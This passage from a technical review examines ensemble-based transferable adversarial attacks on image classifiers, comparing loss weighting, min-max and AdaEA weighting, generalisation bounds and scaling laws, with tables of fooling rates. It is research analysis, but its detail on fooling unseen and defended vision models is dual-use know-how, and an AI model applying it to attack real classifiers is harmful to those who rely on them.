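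Weng and colleagues therefore dropped the bracket and the vanishing factor, and kept only the comparison over non-target classes:

L_total = L_attack + λ Σₛ KL(q ‖ qₛ)

The non-target logits now shape the perturbation throughout, however certain the surrogates become about t.

The next table compares the plain ensemble with the two versions of the penalty. The targeted results use a single target class, "sea lion", so they differ from those in the table above.

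| Attack | Untargeted, surrogates | Untargeted, unseen | Targeted, surrogates | Targeted, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged logits | 79.61 | 67.75 | 51.41 | 18.83 |
| With full KL term | 83.60 | 70.79 | 63.12 | 27.66 |
| With non-target term only | 88.49 | 75.93 | 65.16 | 32.65 |

In the targeted attack, the full KL term achieves most of the possible gain on the surrogates but a smaller share of it on unseen networks. In the untargeted attack, it achieves less than half of the possible gain on either group. It also leaves VGG-16 well ahead, at 95.27%, compared with 79.77% for ResNet-50 and 75.75% for DenseNet-121. With the non-target term, the three surrogates are within about five points of one another, at 90.89%, 89.02% and 85.55%.

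Weng and colleagues attribute the improvement to "non-target knowledge", the information in how a network ranks the classes it doesn't choose. A simpler explanation may be that the penalty evens out the scale of the networks' logits. A network whose non-target logits are spread over hundreds of points produces a sharply peaked q, while one whose logits are spread over a few points produces a flat one. The two can match only if their logits have a similar scale, so the penalty counteracts the imbalance that let VGG-16 dominate. The plots for the complete method fit this explanation, since VGG-16's logits have shrunk and the others' have grown, and all three networks' logits now extend to roughly 50 or 60.

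Each network's correlation with the average is now between 0.91 and 0.93. For three equally spread sets of logits, a correlation of 0.93 with their average corresponds to about 0.8 between any two of them, which is not much above the earlier value of about 0.7. Most of the change in the diagnostic could therefore come from equalizing the scales of the logits, and a smaller part from real agreement about classes. Simply dividing VGG-16's logits by a constant would test this, but none of the ablations does so.

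The penalty can also be too strong. The targeted fooling rate dropped sharply at λ = 3. The attack transferred best at λ = 1 in both settings, though the targeted attack did best on the surrogates at λ = 0.1.

### More weight for the surrogate that is harder to fool

The complete method also replaces the equal weights with weights that change during the optimisation. The idea comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*. (The NeurIPS machine-learning conference published a later version in 2021 as *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*.) They treat the ensemble attack as a contest between the perturbation and the weights. Let Fₛ(δ) be the attack loss on surrogate s, which is high when the attack on s is failing, and let K be the number of surrogates. The problem is

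minimise over δ, maximise over w:  Σₛ wₛ Fₛ(δ) − (γ/2) Σₛ (wₛ − 1/K)²

where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Without the last term, the maximisation would put all the weight on the single surrogate with the highest loss, and the attack would jump from one surrogate to another. The penalty with strength γ keeps the weights near 1/K. A very large γ brings back the ordinary average.

For a fixed perturbation the best weights are easy to work out. As long as none of them falls below zero,

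wₛ = 1/K + (Fₛ − F̄)/γ

where F̄ is the mean loss over the surrogates. With three surrogates, γ = 3 and losses of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. In practice the attack doesn't solve for the weights exactly. It alternates one gradient step on δ with one on w, so the extra cost over an ordinary ensemble attack is small.

Wang and colleagues tested this with image-specific perturbations on four small classifiers of handwritten digits, A to D. With equal weights and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 on a 0–1 pixel scale, accuracy on the perturbed images fell to about 1% or less for A and B, but was still 41% for C and 35% for D, and 48.17% of images fooled all four models. With adaptive weights, accuracy fell to 7% for C and 6% for D and rose by at most one or two points for A and B, so 90.16% of images fooled all four. D's weight rose to 0.45 early on and settled at 0.3 once the attack on D had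 caught up. These are white-box results, and counting only the images that fool every model favours a method designed around the worst case.

The same paper also applies the weights to images instead of models. The attacker looks for one perturbation that works on a small group of images and gives more weight to the images that are harder to attack. For groups of ten CIFAR-10 images on GoogLeNet, the share of groups in which every image fooled the network rose from 0.4% to 2.4%, but the share of individual images that fooled it, the fooling rate, fell from 59% to 45%. On another network, both shares rose. Giving more weight to the hardest images can lower the fooling rate because that rate is an average over all images.

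*Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (2019) applies the idea to a universal perturbation for an ensemble. It assigns a separate weight to every pair of a model and an image class, and estimates gradients from the models' outputs. The perturbation succeeded on around 80% of images for each pair. The images it failed on were mostly hard to attack even with a perturbation of their own, which suggests that the weights had removed most of the avoidable unevenness. This result is also white-box, so it doesn't measure transfer.

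Weng and colleagues ran this weighting both alone and together with the non-target term, and measured transfer.

| Attack | Untargeted, surrogates | Untargeted, unseen | Targeted, surrogates | Targeted, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged logits | 79.61 | 67.75 | 44.11 | 14.26 |
| Averaged losses | 75.42 | 65.07 | 56.31 | 20.69 |
| Min-max weights | 86.38 | 72.48 | 58.04 | 21.87 |
| Both remedies, on losses | 88.81 | 76.91 | 59.83 | 25.65 |
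| Both remedies, on logits | 88.94 | 77.04 | 60.76 | 26.77 |

The min-max version that Weng and colleagues compare against weights the surrogates' losses, so it should be compared with the row for averaged losses. By that comparison, adapting the weights adds 7.4 points of transfer to the untargeted attack but only 1.2 to the targeted one. The gain over averaged logits looks large in both settings, but in the targeted setting all but 1.2 points of it come from switching from logits to losses. The small targeted gain from adapting the weights makes sense because the floor in the targeted loss already shifts effort to the surrogates that the attack has not yet fooled, which leaves the weights less to correct.

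Min-max weighting adds little once the non-target term is in place. In the untargeted attack, the non-target term alone reaches 75.93% on unseen networks, and adding the weights raises this to 77.04%. For the "sea lion" class, the weights add 1.4 points. The choice between logits and losses also almost stops mattering, with a difference of 0.1 points in the untargeted attack and 1.1 in the targeted one. This is probably because weights, penalties and combination rules can all correct an imbalance between surrogates, so after one has corrected most of it, the others have little left to correct.

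### Which unseen networks gain

Averaging obscures a difference in results between the VGG networks and all the other models. In the next table, "both" means that both remedies were applied to averaged logits. WideResNet-50-2 is a ResNet with wider layers, and VGG-19-BN is VGG-19 with a normalisation step added after its layers.

| Unseen network | Untargeted, averaged logits | Untargeted, min-max | Untargeted, both | Targeted, averaged logits | Targeted, both |
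|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 77.25 | 72.54 | 77.98 | 13.37 | 18.25 |
| VGG-13 | 89.62 | 82.10 | 86.21 | 26.81 | 31.56 |
| VGG-19-BN | 89.07 | 84.82 | 89.00 | 30.77 | 39.61 |
| ResNet-18 | 59.98 | 69.36 | 74.04 | 7.84 | 21.35 |
| ResNet-101 | 53.87 | 70.38 | 73.91 | 6.74 | 23.01 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 64.09 | 75.39 | 78.66 | 10.99 | 33.03 |
| DenseNet-161 | 57.80 | 70.48 | 74.65 | 15.70 | 38.72 |
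| GoogLeNet | 50.33 | 54.78 | 61.83 | 1.87 | 8.62 |

In the untargeted attack, the success rate rises by 20 points on ResNet-101 and by 14 to 17 points on the other networks related to ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. It falls by about one point on average on the three VGG networks, with VGG-13 down from 89.62% to 86.21%. On VGG-16 itself, it drops from 95.77% to 91.17%. The method has shifted influence from the VGG family to the ResNet and DenseNet families, and success on unseen networks has shifted in the same direction.

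The overall gain of 9.3 points therefore depends on which networks are in the test set. Seven of the eight share a family with one of the surrogates, and four of those seven belong to the families that the plain ensemble neglected. A test on VGG networks alone would have shown a small loss, while a test on the four ResNets and DenseNets would have shown a gain of about 16 points.

GoogLeNet is the only unseen network without a relative among the surrogates, so it is the best test of whether balancing helps against an unfamiliar architecture. With balancing, its fooling rate rises from 50.33% to 61.83%. This gain is larger than the average and can't come from giving more influence to a close relative. But GoogLeNet is only one network, and it is convolutional like the surrogates. None of the unseen networks is a vision transformer, though these were already common by 2023.

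Min-max weighting alone lowers the attack's scores on the VGG networks by 4 to 8 points each. The full method adds the non-target term, which recovers most of that loss and raises the scores on the other networks further. Reducing VGG-16's weight seems to discard something useful about VGG networks in general, and making the surrogates agree loses less of it.

The targeted attack now succeeds more often on every unseen network, including the VGGs. VGG-13 assigns 31.56% of images to the target class, up from 26.81% with the plain ensemble, even though fewer labels change overall (73.99%, down from 80.68%). The plain ensemble was evidently changing many VGG-13 labels to classes other than the target. Success rates are still low, with nearly three quarters of images not classified as the target on an average unseen network and more than nine in ten on GoogLeNet.

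Weng and colleagues also tested the untargeted perturbations on defended models. Three of the defences change how the network learns: AugMix trains on mixtures of distorted copies of each image, another trains on restyled ImageNet photographs, and the third is adversarial training. The fourth, the neural representation purifier (NRP), cleans each image before classification without changing the network. An ensemble perturbation did better than one from a single surrogate against the three training-based defences, but hardly any better against NRP. The non-target term clearly improved on the plain ensemble, and min-max weighting added a little more.

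The bar charts of these results have scales that stop at 60% for AugMix and restyled training and at 30% for NRP and adversarial training. Balancing the ensemble therefore helps against defences, but most predictions on the better-defended models don't change. The paper compares its ensembles with perturbations made on one surrogate only in these charts, so it doesn't show how much an ensemble dominated by VGG-16 improves on VGG-16 alone against undefended networks.

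### Adaptive weights between convolutional networks and transformers

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023) adapt the weights by a nearly opposite rule in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, giving more weight to the surrogate whose gradient works best on the other surrogates. Their attack, AdaEA, makes image-specific perturbations and targets the gap between convolutional networks and vision transformers, whose gradients differ far more than those of two networks of the same kind.

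At every iteration, AdaEA takes a trial step along each surrogate's gradient. It measures the loss that surrogate i's step causes on another surrogate k, and divides it by the loss that k's own step causes on k. A ratio near 1 means that i's step attacks k almost as well as k's own. For each surrogate, AdaEA averages these ratios over all the other surrogates, multiplies the average by 10, and turns the results into weights with a softmax. Because of the factor of 10, a surrogate with an average ratio of 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

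AdaEA then filters the combined gradient pixel by pixel. Each surrogate's gradient has three components at a pixel, one per colour channel, and AdaEA computes the cosine similarity between these gradients. Where the average is −0.3 or lower, the gradients point in clearly opposed directions, so AdaEA sets the combined gradient to zero and leaves the pixel unchanged in that step.

The surrogates were two small convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and Inception-v3) and two small transformers (ViT-Tiny and DeiT-Tiny), and ε was 8/255. On CIFAR-10, AdaEA raised the average success rate on eight unseen networks from 26.6% with equal weights to 45.1%. In the ablation, the weights alone added 12.5 points and the filter alone added 15.1, but together they added only 17.5, so their gains overlap, much as those of min-max weighting and the non-target term do. The filter helped most on transformers, doubling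 the success rate from 24% to 48%.

The gain also depends on how much the surrogates disagree. With two convolutional networks and two transformers as surrogates, AdaEA raised the success rate on unseen transformers from 24% to 51%. With three transformers, it raised that rate by only three percentage points and brought no improvement on convolutional networks.

On ImageNet, however, AdaEA's average rose by only three points, from 46.4% to 49.4%. Later tests by other groups also had mixed results. Zou and colleagues ran AdaEA on ImageNet with the same four types of surrogate and the same budget. With plain steps, it beat equal weights by 10.5 points on transformers and 14 on convolutional networks. When they combined it with momentum and random resizing of the input, which make the underlying attack much stronger, the gains shrank to 4.8 and 0.4 points. Against defences, this combination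 did two to three points worse than equal weights.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used four convolutional surrogates, momentum and ε = 16/255. AdaEA averaged 67.1% over 13 networks and defences, against 66.8% for the equal-weight ensemble, but was slightly behind on the four unseen transformers. The paper's summary recommends adapting the weights or regularising the gradients instead of weighting the models equally, but its results hardly support this. Of the four such methods it cites, only AdaEA beat the equal-weight average, while SVRE, the common weakness attack and SMER fell 0.6 to 7.1 points below it.

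AdaEA's rule may not help a universal perturbation. Min-max weighting shifts weight towards the surrogate that is hardest to fool, and away from VGG-16 in Weng and colleagues' ensemble. AdaEA gives more weight to the surrogate whose gradient transfers best. VGG-16 had the highest average transfer of the six networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared in 2016, so AdaEA might well strengthen the dominance that Weng and colleagues tried to remove. AdaEA's filter would also need changing, because the surrogates' gradients may agree at a pixel in one photograph and disagree there in the next, while a universal perturbation has the same value at that pixel for every photograph.

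## Why more varied models should improve transfer

Adding surrogates to an attack is a little like adding data to a training set. A classifier trained on too few photographs overfits to them, and a perturbation optimised on one network can overfit to quirks that no other network has. Dong and colleagues drew this comparison when they introduced momentum into the attack. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) develops it into a theory by swapping the roles of models and data in standard results on how classifiers generalise. The paper's theory and experiments concern image-specific perturbations.

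### Surrogates as a sample of models

Suppose that the surrogates and every network the attacker might face come from one population of models. Write θ for a model drawn from it, f_θ(x) for its output on the perturbed image x, and ℓ for a loss that is high when the model is wrong about the true label y. The attacker would like to maximise the population loss,

L_P(x) = E_θ[ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ],

but can only compute the average over the N surrogates at hand,

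L_E(x) = (1/N) Σₛ ℓ(fₛ(x), y).

Let x* be the image within the budget that has the highest population loss, and x the image that the attack finds by maximising L_E. The transferability error is

TE(x) = L_P(x*) − L_P(x).

It measures how far an attack falls short of the best possible attack on the population, so it is zero when no other allowed image would do better. If all the models are robust, it can be zero even for an attack that fools none of them.

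Because x maximises L_E, the difference L_E(x) − L_E(x*) is at least zero, and adding it to the error can't make the result smaller. Rearranging gives

TE(x) ≤ [ L_P(x*) − L_E(x*) ] + [ L_E(x) − L_P(x) ],

which is at most twice the largest gap between L_P and L_E on any image. If the surrogates' average loss stays close to the population's on every image the attacker could produce, the attack is close to the best possible. The argument needs a true maximum of L_E, though. Ten or twenty gradient steps may not reach one, and any shortfall adds directly to the bound.

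### Vulnerability and diversity

Yao and colleagues next split the population loss into two parts. They take the simplest case, with two classes labelled −1 and +1 and the squared loss (f − y)². Let f̄ be the average output over the population. Write f_θ − y as (f_θ − f̄) + (f̄ − y) and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because deviations from a mean do, which leaves

L_P(x) = (f̄(x) − y)² + Var_θ f_θ(x)

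TE(x) = L_P(x*) − (f̄(x) − y)² − Var_θ f_θ(x).

They call the squared term "vulnerability" and the variance "diversity". For a fixed population and budget, L_P(x*) is constant, so the error falls when either term rises. Yao and colleagues conclude that attackers should choose strong and diverse surrogates, but warn that the two terms trade off.

The following example, calculated for this report, shows what the split rewards. The true label is +1, and each of three models predicts the sign of its output.

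| Outputs | Mean loss | Vulnerability | Variance | Models fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, +1 | 2.67 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 2 of 3 |
| −1/3, −1/3, −1/3 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| −1, −1, −1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 3 of 3 |

The first perturbation has a higher loss than the second, so it counts as more transferable even though it fools one fewer model. Like cross-entropy in the earlier two-surrogate example, the squared loss keeps rising on a model that is already wrong. Here it rises by 2.22 as the model's output goes from −1/3 to −1. The models' average output is −1/3 under both perturbations, so the difference in loss comes entirely from variance.

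The third perturbation is the best and has no variance. If every output is exactly −1 or +1 and the perturbation fools a share q of the models, the loss is 4q, the vulnerability is 4q² and the variance is 4q(1 − q). The loss is therefore proportional to the share of models fooled. The variance rises until the perturbation fools half the models and then falls back to zero, so it mostly reflects how many models the perturbation fools.

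The split also doesn't directly show which surrogates to choose. The variance is taken over the population, which stays the same when one surrogate replaces another, so the replacement affects the error only through the image x the attack produces. A more varied population would have a higher variance on some images, but also a different L_P(x*).

For more than two classes, Yao and colleagues prove a similar result with the KL divergence. In the notation used earlier for Weng and colleagues' penalty, where p is the softmax of the averaged logits and pₛ the output distribution of surrogate s, it becomes

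(1/N) Σₛ [ −log pₛ(y) ] = −log p(y) + (1/N) Σₛ KL(p ‖ pₛ).

The left side is the averaged-losses objective, and the first term on the right is the averaged-logits objective. The last term is the surrogates' disagreement, which has the same form as the full KL penalty that Weng and colleagues tried. In an untargeted attack, maximising the averaged-losses objective therefore rewards disagreement, maximising the averaged-logits objective ignores it, and adding the penalty discourages it. Transfer improved in that order in Weng and colleagues' universal attacks, though the penalty may have helped by limiting VGG-16's dominance. Averaged logits also beat averaged losses in Dong and colleagues' image-specific attacks.

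These comparisons are evidence against making disagreement a goal of the optimisation, but not against choosing dissimilar surrogates. This distinction also helps resolve a conflict in the literature that Yao and colleagues point out. Some researchers create more varied surrogates, for example by randomly altering a network's internal features, while SVRE and AdaEA reduce the variation between surrogates' gradients. Yao and colleagues suggest that the two approaches favour different sides of the trade-off between vulnerability and diversity. But an attacker can use both, because the first changes which models the attack uses and the second changes how it combines their gradients.

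### What makes the bound tighter

The surrogates' average loss is a poor guide to the population's if perturbed images can fool almost any subset of the surrogates and spare the rest. To test for this, toss a coin for each surrogate, then look for an image with a high loss on the "heads" models and a low loss on the "tails" models. If such images exist for nearly every set of tosses, fooling these particular N models is weak evidence about any others. Yao and colleagues measure this freedom with a version of Rademacher complexity, a standard quantity in learning theory:

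R_N = E_σ[ max over x of (1/N) Σₛ σₛ ℓ(fₛ(x), y) ]

where each σₛ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For fully connected networks with d layers, they prove that

R_N ≤ (1 + √(2d ln 2)) · rT / √N.

Here r is the largest input norm, and T is the product, over all layers, of the largest weight norm any surrogate has in that layer. More surrogates and smaller weights both lower the limit. Because T is a product, it can be very large for a deep network. With a norm of 3 in each of 16 layers, T is about 43 million.

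The full bound adds a term for dependence between the surrogates. If the loss lies between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − κ,

TE(x) ≤ 4R_N + √( (18γM²/N) · ln( 2^(2+1/γ) · H^(1/α) / κ ) )

where α can be any number above 1 and γ = α/(α − 1). H is the Hellinger integral of order α, which compares the joint distribution of the surrogates' parameters with the distribution they would have if they were independent. It equals 1 for independent surrogates and grows with dependence. The bound therefore tightens with more surrogates, less dependence between them and lower complexity.

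It is too loose to predict how much any of these would help a real attack. Take independent surrogates, α = 2 and 95% confidence. The second term is then about M√(170/N). The error can never exceed M, so the bound carries no information until there are 171 surrogates, even if R_N is zero. The best choice of α lowers that number only to about 90, while the ensembles discussed so far have three to six members. (The next section covers a convergence theorem and a growth law fitted to measured success rates.)

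Exact copies are the simplest example of dependence between surrogates, and adding them can't by itself make the bound small. Suppose that m of the N surrogates are independent networks, the other N − m are exact copies of them, and each network has t equally likely parameter settings. With α = 2, the copies add 18M² ln t · (N − m)/N under the square root in the bound, the same form as in a simplified case that Yao and colleagues work out. As the attacker adds more copies, this term approaches 18M² ln t instead of zero.

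Public models are rarely exact copies of each other, but many are trained on ImageNet and some start from the same pretrained weights. Yao and colleagues avoid assuming independence because networks trained on similar tasks tend to get the same easy images right and the same hard ones wrong. Their theorem allows for dependence but gives a weaker guarantee. H can't be used to rank ensembles, because nobody can compute it for networks with millions of weights.

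The theorem assumes that the target comes from the same population as the surrogates. Yao and colleagues extend it to a population of all models with low error, which can include different architectures. But a handful of popular ImageNet networks isn't a random sample of possible targets, because attackers pick surrogates by hand from what is available, and a target might be adversarially trained or trained on private data.

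### What the experiments show about diversity

Yao and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They used six small architectures: fully connected networks with one to three hidden layers, and convolutional networks with one to three convolutional layers. They trained 54 models by combining each architecture with three kinds of image transformation and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The target was a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on each dataset. They ran a momentum attack for 20 steps and tracked the squared loss, the variance of the outputs and the attack's success on the target.

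Success and loss rose steadily with the number of steps. The variance was only about a tenth of the loss, so vulnerability accounted for most of the trend. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the variance first rose and then fell. Yao and colleagues link this to a trade-off between complexity and diversity, and to the irregular behaviour of variance in other deep learning studies. It may have a simpler explanation. In the formula for outputs of −1 and +1, the variance has to fall once the attack fools more than half the models, and it is exactly a tenth of the loss when the attack fools 90% of them. This explanation fits the CIFAR-10 results less well, because the variance kept rising for fully connected networks, while for convolutional networks it fell with weak weight decay and rose with strong weight decay.

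A second experiment enlarged the ensemble step by step to 18 models, starting with fully connected networks and then adding convolutional ones. The success rate rose on all three datasets. The variance also rose on the two simpler datasets, but on CIFAR-10 it sometimes fell, and it was about one hundredth of the vulnerability.

If diversity means the variance term, these results give little support to the idea that it drives transfer. That term makes up between 1% and 10% of the loss, so it can't explain much of the improvement. Dissimilar surrogates could still help the attack find a better perturbation, but that benefit would appear mainly as vulnerability, because a better perturbation makes the average model more wrong.

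The 18-model experiment does not isolate the effect of variety, because ensemble size and variety increased together. The surrogates added last were also convolutional, like the ResNet-18 target, so part of the gain may come from a closer resemblance to the target. Isolating the effect would require ensembles of equal size that differ only in variety.

The evidence on complexity is more direct, but the effects are modest. When Yao and colleagues capped the norm of each weight vector, accuracy under attack, averaged over the six architectures, was 92.1% with the tightest cap of 0.1, 77.9% with a cap of 1, and 80.5% with a cap of 5. Surrogates can therefore be too simple as well as too complex. Almost all of the change was in the fully connected networks, since accuracy for the convolutional ones stayed above 95% at every cap.

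On ImageNet, they fine-tuned VGG-16, Inception-v3 and Visformer (a transformer with convolutional layers) with a loss that encourages sparse outputs. This reduced the weight norms by 11%, 1% and 21%, respectively. The average success rate on five other networks, three of them transformers, rose by 1.3 to 1.9 points, depending on the attack. The fine-tuning changed more than the size of the weights, so lower complexity may not be the only cause of the increase.

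### Similar gradients and smooth models

An earlier theory explains transfer through gradients instead of outputs. In *TRS*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) wanted to prevent transfer, so that an attack on one member of a defensive ensemble would not fool the others. They consider an image-specific perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε, made on one model and tested on another. Their theory uses S, the cosine similarity between the two models' loss gradients with respect to the image, and the models' smoothness. A model is β-smooth if moving the image by a distance u changes its loss gradient by at most βu, so when β is small, the gradient at one image predicts the loss well at nearby images.

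For a targeted attack, they prove that the probability of transfer is at most

(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / ( ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² )

as long as the denominator is positive. Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on clean images, ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either model has for the target class before the attack, B is the largest gradient norm, and S is the largest cosine over all inputs. The square root has a geometric meaning. If two gradients are at an angle φ, it equals cos(φ/2), which is the best alignment that one direction can have with both. The more similar the gradients, the higher the limit on transfer.

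A lower bound has the form C − k√(1 − S), with S now the smallest cosine, so more similar gradients raise this bound too. Yao and colleagues summarise this result in reverse, as if less similar gradients improved transfer. Greater smoothness raises the lower bound and reduces the upper one, which makes gradient similarity a better predictor of transfer but does not simply increase or decrease transfer. Both bounds use extreme values over all possible inputs, so a single unusual image can make them uninformative.

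Compared with identical gradients, orthogonal gradients lower the factor 1 + √((1 + S)/2) in the upper bound only from 2 to 1.71, a drop of 15%, whereas halving B halves the whole term. Yang and colleagues also point out that two jagged decision boundaries can run very close together while their gradients are orthogonal almost everywhere. A perturbation that pushes an input across one boundary would then usually push it across the other.

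Their ablation supports this. They trained ensembles on CIFAR-10 and attacked each one as a whole with white-box, image-specific perturbations at ε = 0.01 on a 0–1 pixel scale. With a penalty on gradient similarity alone, the ensemble classified 0% of perturbed images correctly. Adding a penalty on gradient size at the training images raised this to 15.7%, and penalising the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of each image raised it to 50.5%. Attacking the whole ensemble measures transfer only indirectly. However, in a separate test of transfer between ensemble members, attacks still transferred well in GAL, an earlier defence that also relied on dissimilar gradients.

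An attacker wants the opposite, a direction that matches the target's gradient, and this shows more clearly why varied surrogates should help. Suppose that all gradients have the same length, any two surrogates have a cosine of a, and each surrogate has a cosine of b with the target. The cosine between the averaged surrogate gradient and the target's gradient is then

b / √( (1 + (N − 1)a) / N ).

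The table gives this alignment for b = 0.1, a value chosen for illustration.

| Surrogates | a = 0 | a = 0.1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Averaging the surrogates' gradients cancels the parts unique to each surrogate and keeps the part they share with the target. It also keeps what the surrogates share with one another but not with the target, so similar surrogates help less. Averaging over sixteen surrogates with orthogonal gradients quadruples the alignment with the target's gradient, while averaging over sixteen similar ones improves it by only about a third.

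The comparison holds b fixed, which is hard to do in practice. Replacing a close relative of the target with an unrelated network makes the ensemble more varied but may also make it less like the target. With four surrogates, reducing a from 0.5 to 0.1 brings no benefit if b also falls from 0.10 to 0.07. Variety is therefore most useful when the attacker doesn't know which family the target belongs to. Weng and colleagues' results fit this. Giving the ResNet and DenseNet surrogates more influence helped most on related models, but it also helped on GoogLeNet, which had no relative in the ensemble.

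### Universal perturbations and the stability argument

Jin, Zhang and colleagues, in *Stochastic Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Fixed Optimization Constraint and Ensured High-probability Transferability* (AAAI 2026), analyse how well a universal perturbation made on a single surrogate generalises. They define the "transferability gap" as the expected difference between the surrogate's loss on the attacker's own images and the target model's loss on unseen images. However, their main bound covers only unseen images on the same model.

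They show that moving to a different model widens the gap by at most L · W₁, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the network's parameters, and W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the surrogate's and the target's parameters. They don't bound this distance for any particular pair of models, and they assume that the attacker knows the target's architecture. The distance isn't defined between VGG-16 and ResNet-50, because their parameters don't correspond. It is also a questionable measure within one architecture. If W₁ compares distributions of parameters, as is usual, it is zero for two networks trained by the same recipe from different random seeds, so switching between them would add nothing to the gap, even though the attacker optimised the perturbation on only one.

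The main bound relies on algorithmic stability, meaning how much the result changes when one training image is replaced. If the attack is run twice, on image sets that differ in a single image, the replaced image is a training image for the first run and an unseen one for the second. If the two runs produce nearly the same perturbation, its loss on that image must be nearly the same in both. The gap in loss between training and unseen images is therefore at most the distance between the two perturbations, averaged over all possible replacements, multiplied by a limit on how fast the loss changes with the image.

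Jin and colleagues argue that existing methods achieve stability but restrict the perturbation. These methods keep δ within the budget and also clip it so that the current image plus δ has valid pixel values. Because a black pixel can't get darker and a white one can't get brighter, a pixel that is black in one training image and white in another forces δ to be zero there if it is to suit both. Jin and colleagues prove that if such an algorithm converges, its perturbation must satisfy the limits of every training image, which may leave almost no room for a perturbation.

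Published perturbations with fooling rates above 90% haven't shrunk to zero, so those attacks either stop long before convergence or limit δ only by the budget, like the basic procedure described at the start.

Their method, stochastic universal adversarial perturbation (SUAP), replaces the changing limits with fixed ones, which are the average lower and upper limits for each pixel over the training images. For example, if a pixel is black in half the images and mid-grey in the rest, a budget of 10 lets δ range from −5 to 10 at that pixel. SUAP also adds random noise to every gradient step. This idea comes from Langevin methods, where noise can narrow the gap between training and test performance.

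Jin and colleagues derive a bound on stability by treating the noisy updates as a stochastic differential equation. The bound falls exponentially at first, then rises roughly with the square root of the number of steps until it levels off. They report that measured gaps on unseen images agree with it. However, the bound is useful at best before it levels off. For an image with D pixel values, the plateau corresponds to a distance of at least 4ε√D between the two perturbations, but two perturbations within the budget can be at most 2ε√D apart.

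A theory of ensemble universal attacks would need to cover generalisation to both unseen images and unseen models. Yao and colleagues' argument can be extended by replacing each model's loss on one image with its average loss over many images. The attacker searches for one pattern instead of a separate perturbation for each image, and so is less free to fool some surrogates but not others. The complexity term can't be larger than the average of the image-specific ones, and it may be much smaller. A universal perturbation should therefore overfit its surrogates less, although the best loss it can reach is also lower. Neither group tests this. In practice, the number of models probably limits transfer more than the number of images. Weng and colleagues, for example, optimised on 50,000 images but only three networks.

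## How many models, and which ones

Most of the attacks described so far combine only a few surrogates. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) tested ensembles of up to 64. (This is a different group from the Liu, Chen and colleagues who averaged probabilities in 2016.) Its perturbations are image-specific and mostly targeted.

### From 1 to 64 surrogates

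Liu's group collected 64 public classifiers, from AlexNet and the VGG family to vision transformers. They chose seven other networks as targets, including Swin transformers, ConvNeXts and ResNeXts. For ensemble sizes doubling from 1 to 64, they picked surrogates at random and perturbed 100 photographs at ε = 8/255 towards one of five target classes (cat, car, ship, deer or bird). The attack combined the common weakness attack (CWA), described earlier, with random changes to each image's frequency content.

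The share of images that an unseen network assigned to the target class fitted a simple formula,

success rate = α log T + C

where T is the number of surrogates. Under this law, every doubling of the ensemble adds the same number of percentage points, so going from 32 to 64 surrogates gains no more than going from 1 to 2. For a given target class, the slope α depended only on the target network, and networks of the same architecture had the same slope. C is the level that the fitted line gives for a single surrogate, and it also varied with the attack's settings. Success varied widely for small ensembles, depending on which models were in the draw.

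A logarithm grows without limit, so the law has to fail as success approaches 100%. Suppose one surrogate reaches 20% and each doubling adds 10 points. The formula then gives 100% for 256 surrogates and an impossible 120% for 1,024. Liu and colleagues cut the perturbation budget ε to 2/255 for their untargeted attacks, because with a larger budget success quickly reaches 100% and levels off. The law therefore describes the middle of the range, in experiments whose budget keeps success rates there.

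The fit is also looser than I would expect of a "law". The mean squared errors correspond to typical misses of five or six percentage points, which is not much more than the sampling error expected from 100 images. A gentle S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends might fit these points equally well.

### A theorem and a fitted curve

The same study proves how fast a larger ensemble should improve the attack. Let L_P(x) again be the loss averaged over all possible models, but now with respect to the target class, so that lower is better for the attacker. Let x* be the image that minimises L_P, and x̂ the image that minimises the average loss over the T surrogates. The gradient of the surrogates' average loss is zero at x̂. Expanding that gradient around x* gives

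0 ≈ g + H(x̂ − x*), so x̂ − x* ≈ −H⁻¹g

where g is the surrogates' average gradient at x* and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Averaged over all models, the gradient at x* is zero. If the surrogates are independent draws, g is an average of T independent terms with mean zero, so by the central limit theorem it shrinks like 1/√T, and so does the distance from x̂ to x*. Near its minimum, L_P grows with the square of that distance:

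L_P(x̂) − L_P(x*) ≈ ½ (x̂ − x*)ᵀ H (x̂ − x*)

The excess loss therefore shrinks like 1/T, and each doubling of the ensemble halves it.

Liu and colleagues say the theorem does not directly explain their measurements. It assumes the models are independent draws from one distribution, but theirs are public networks pretrained on ImageNet, so they treat the theorem only as a sign of convergence. The theorem and the fit also describe different quantities and have different shapes. Under a 1/T law, the first doubling removes half of the initial excess loss and the sixth removes less than 2% of it, whereas under the logarithmic law each doubling adds the same number of points to the success rate.

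Another gap in the derivation is that it sets the gradient to zero, which is right for an unconstrained minimum. With a cap of ε on every pixel, the best image usually lies on the edge of the allowed region, where the gradient need not be zero. For cross-entropy, the theorem gives an excess loss of about D/(2T), where D is the number of pixel values and T is the number of surrogates. For a 224 by 224 colour image and 64 surrogates, that is nearly 1,200, while the measured losses mostly lie between 0 and 10, so ensembles of 64 are evidently far too small for the theorem's limit to apply.

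### When the gradients cancel

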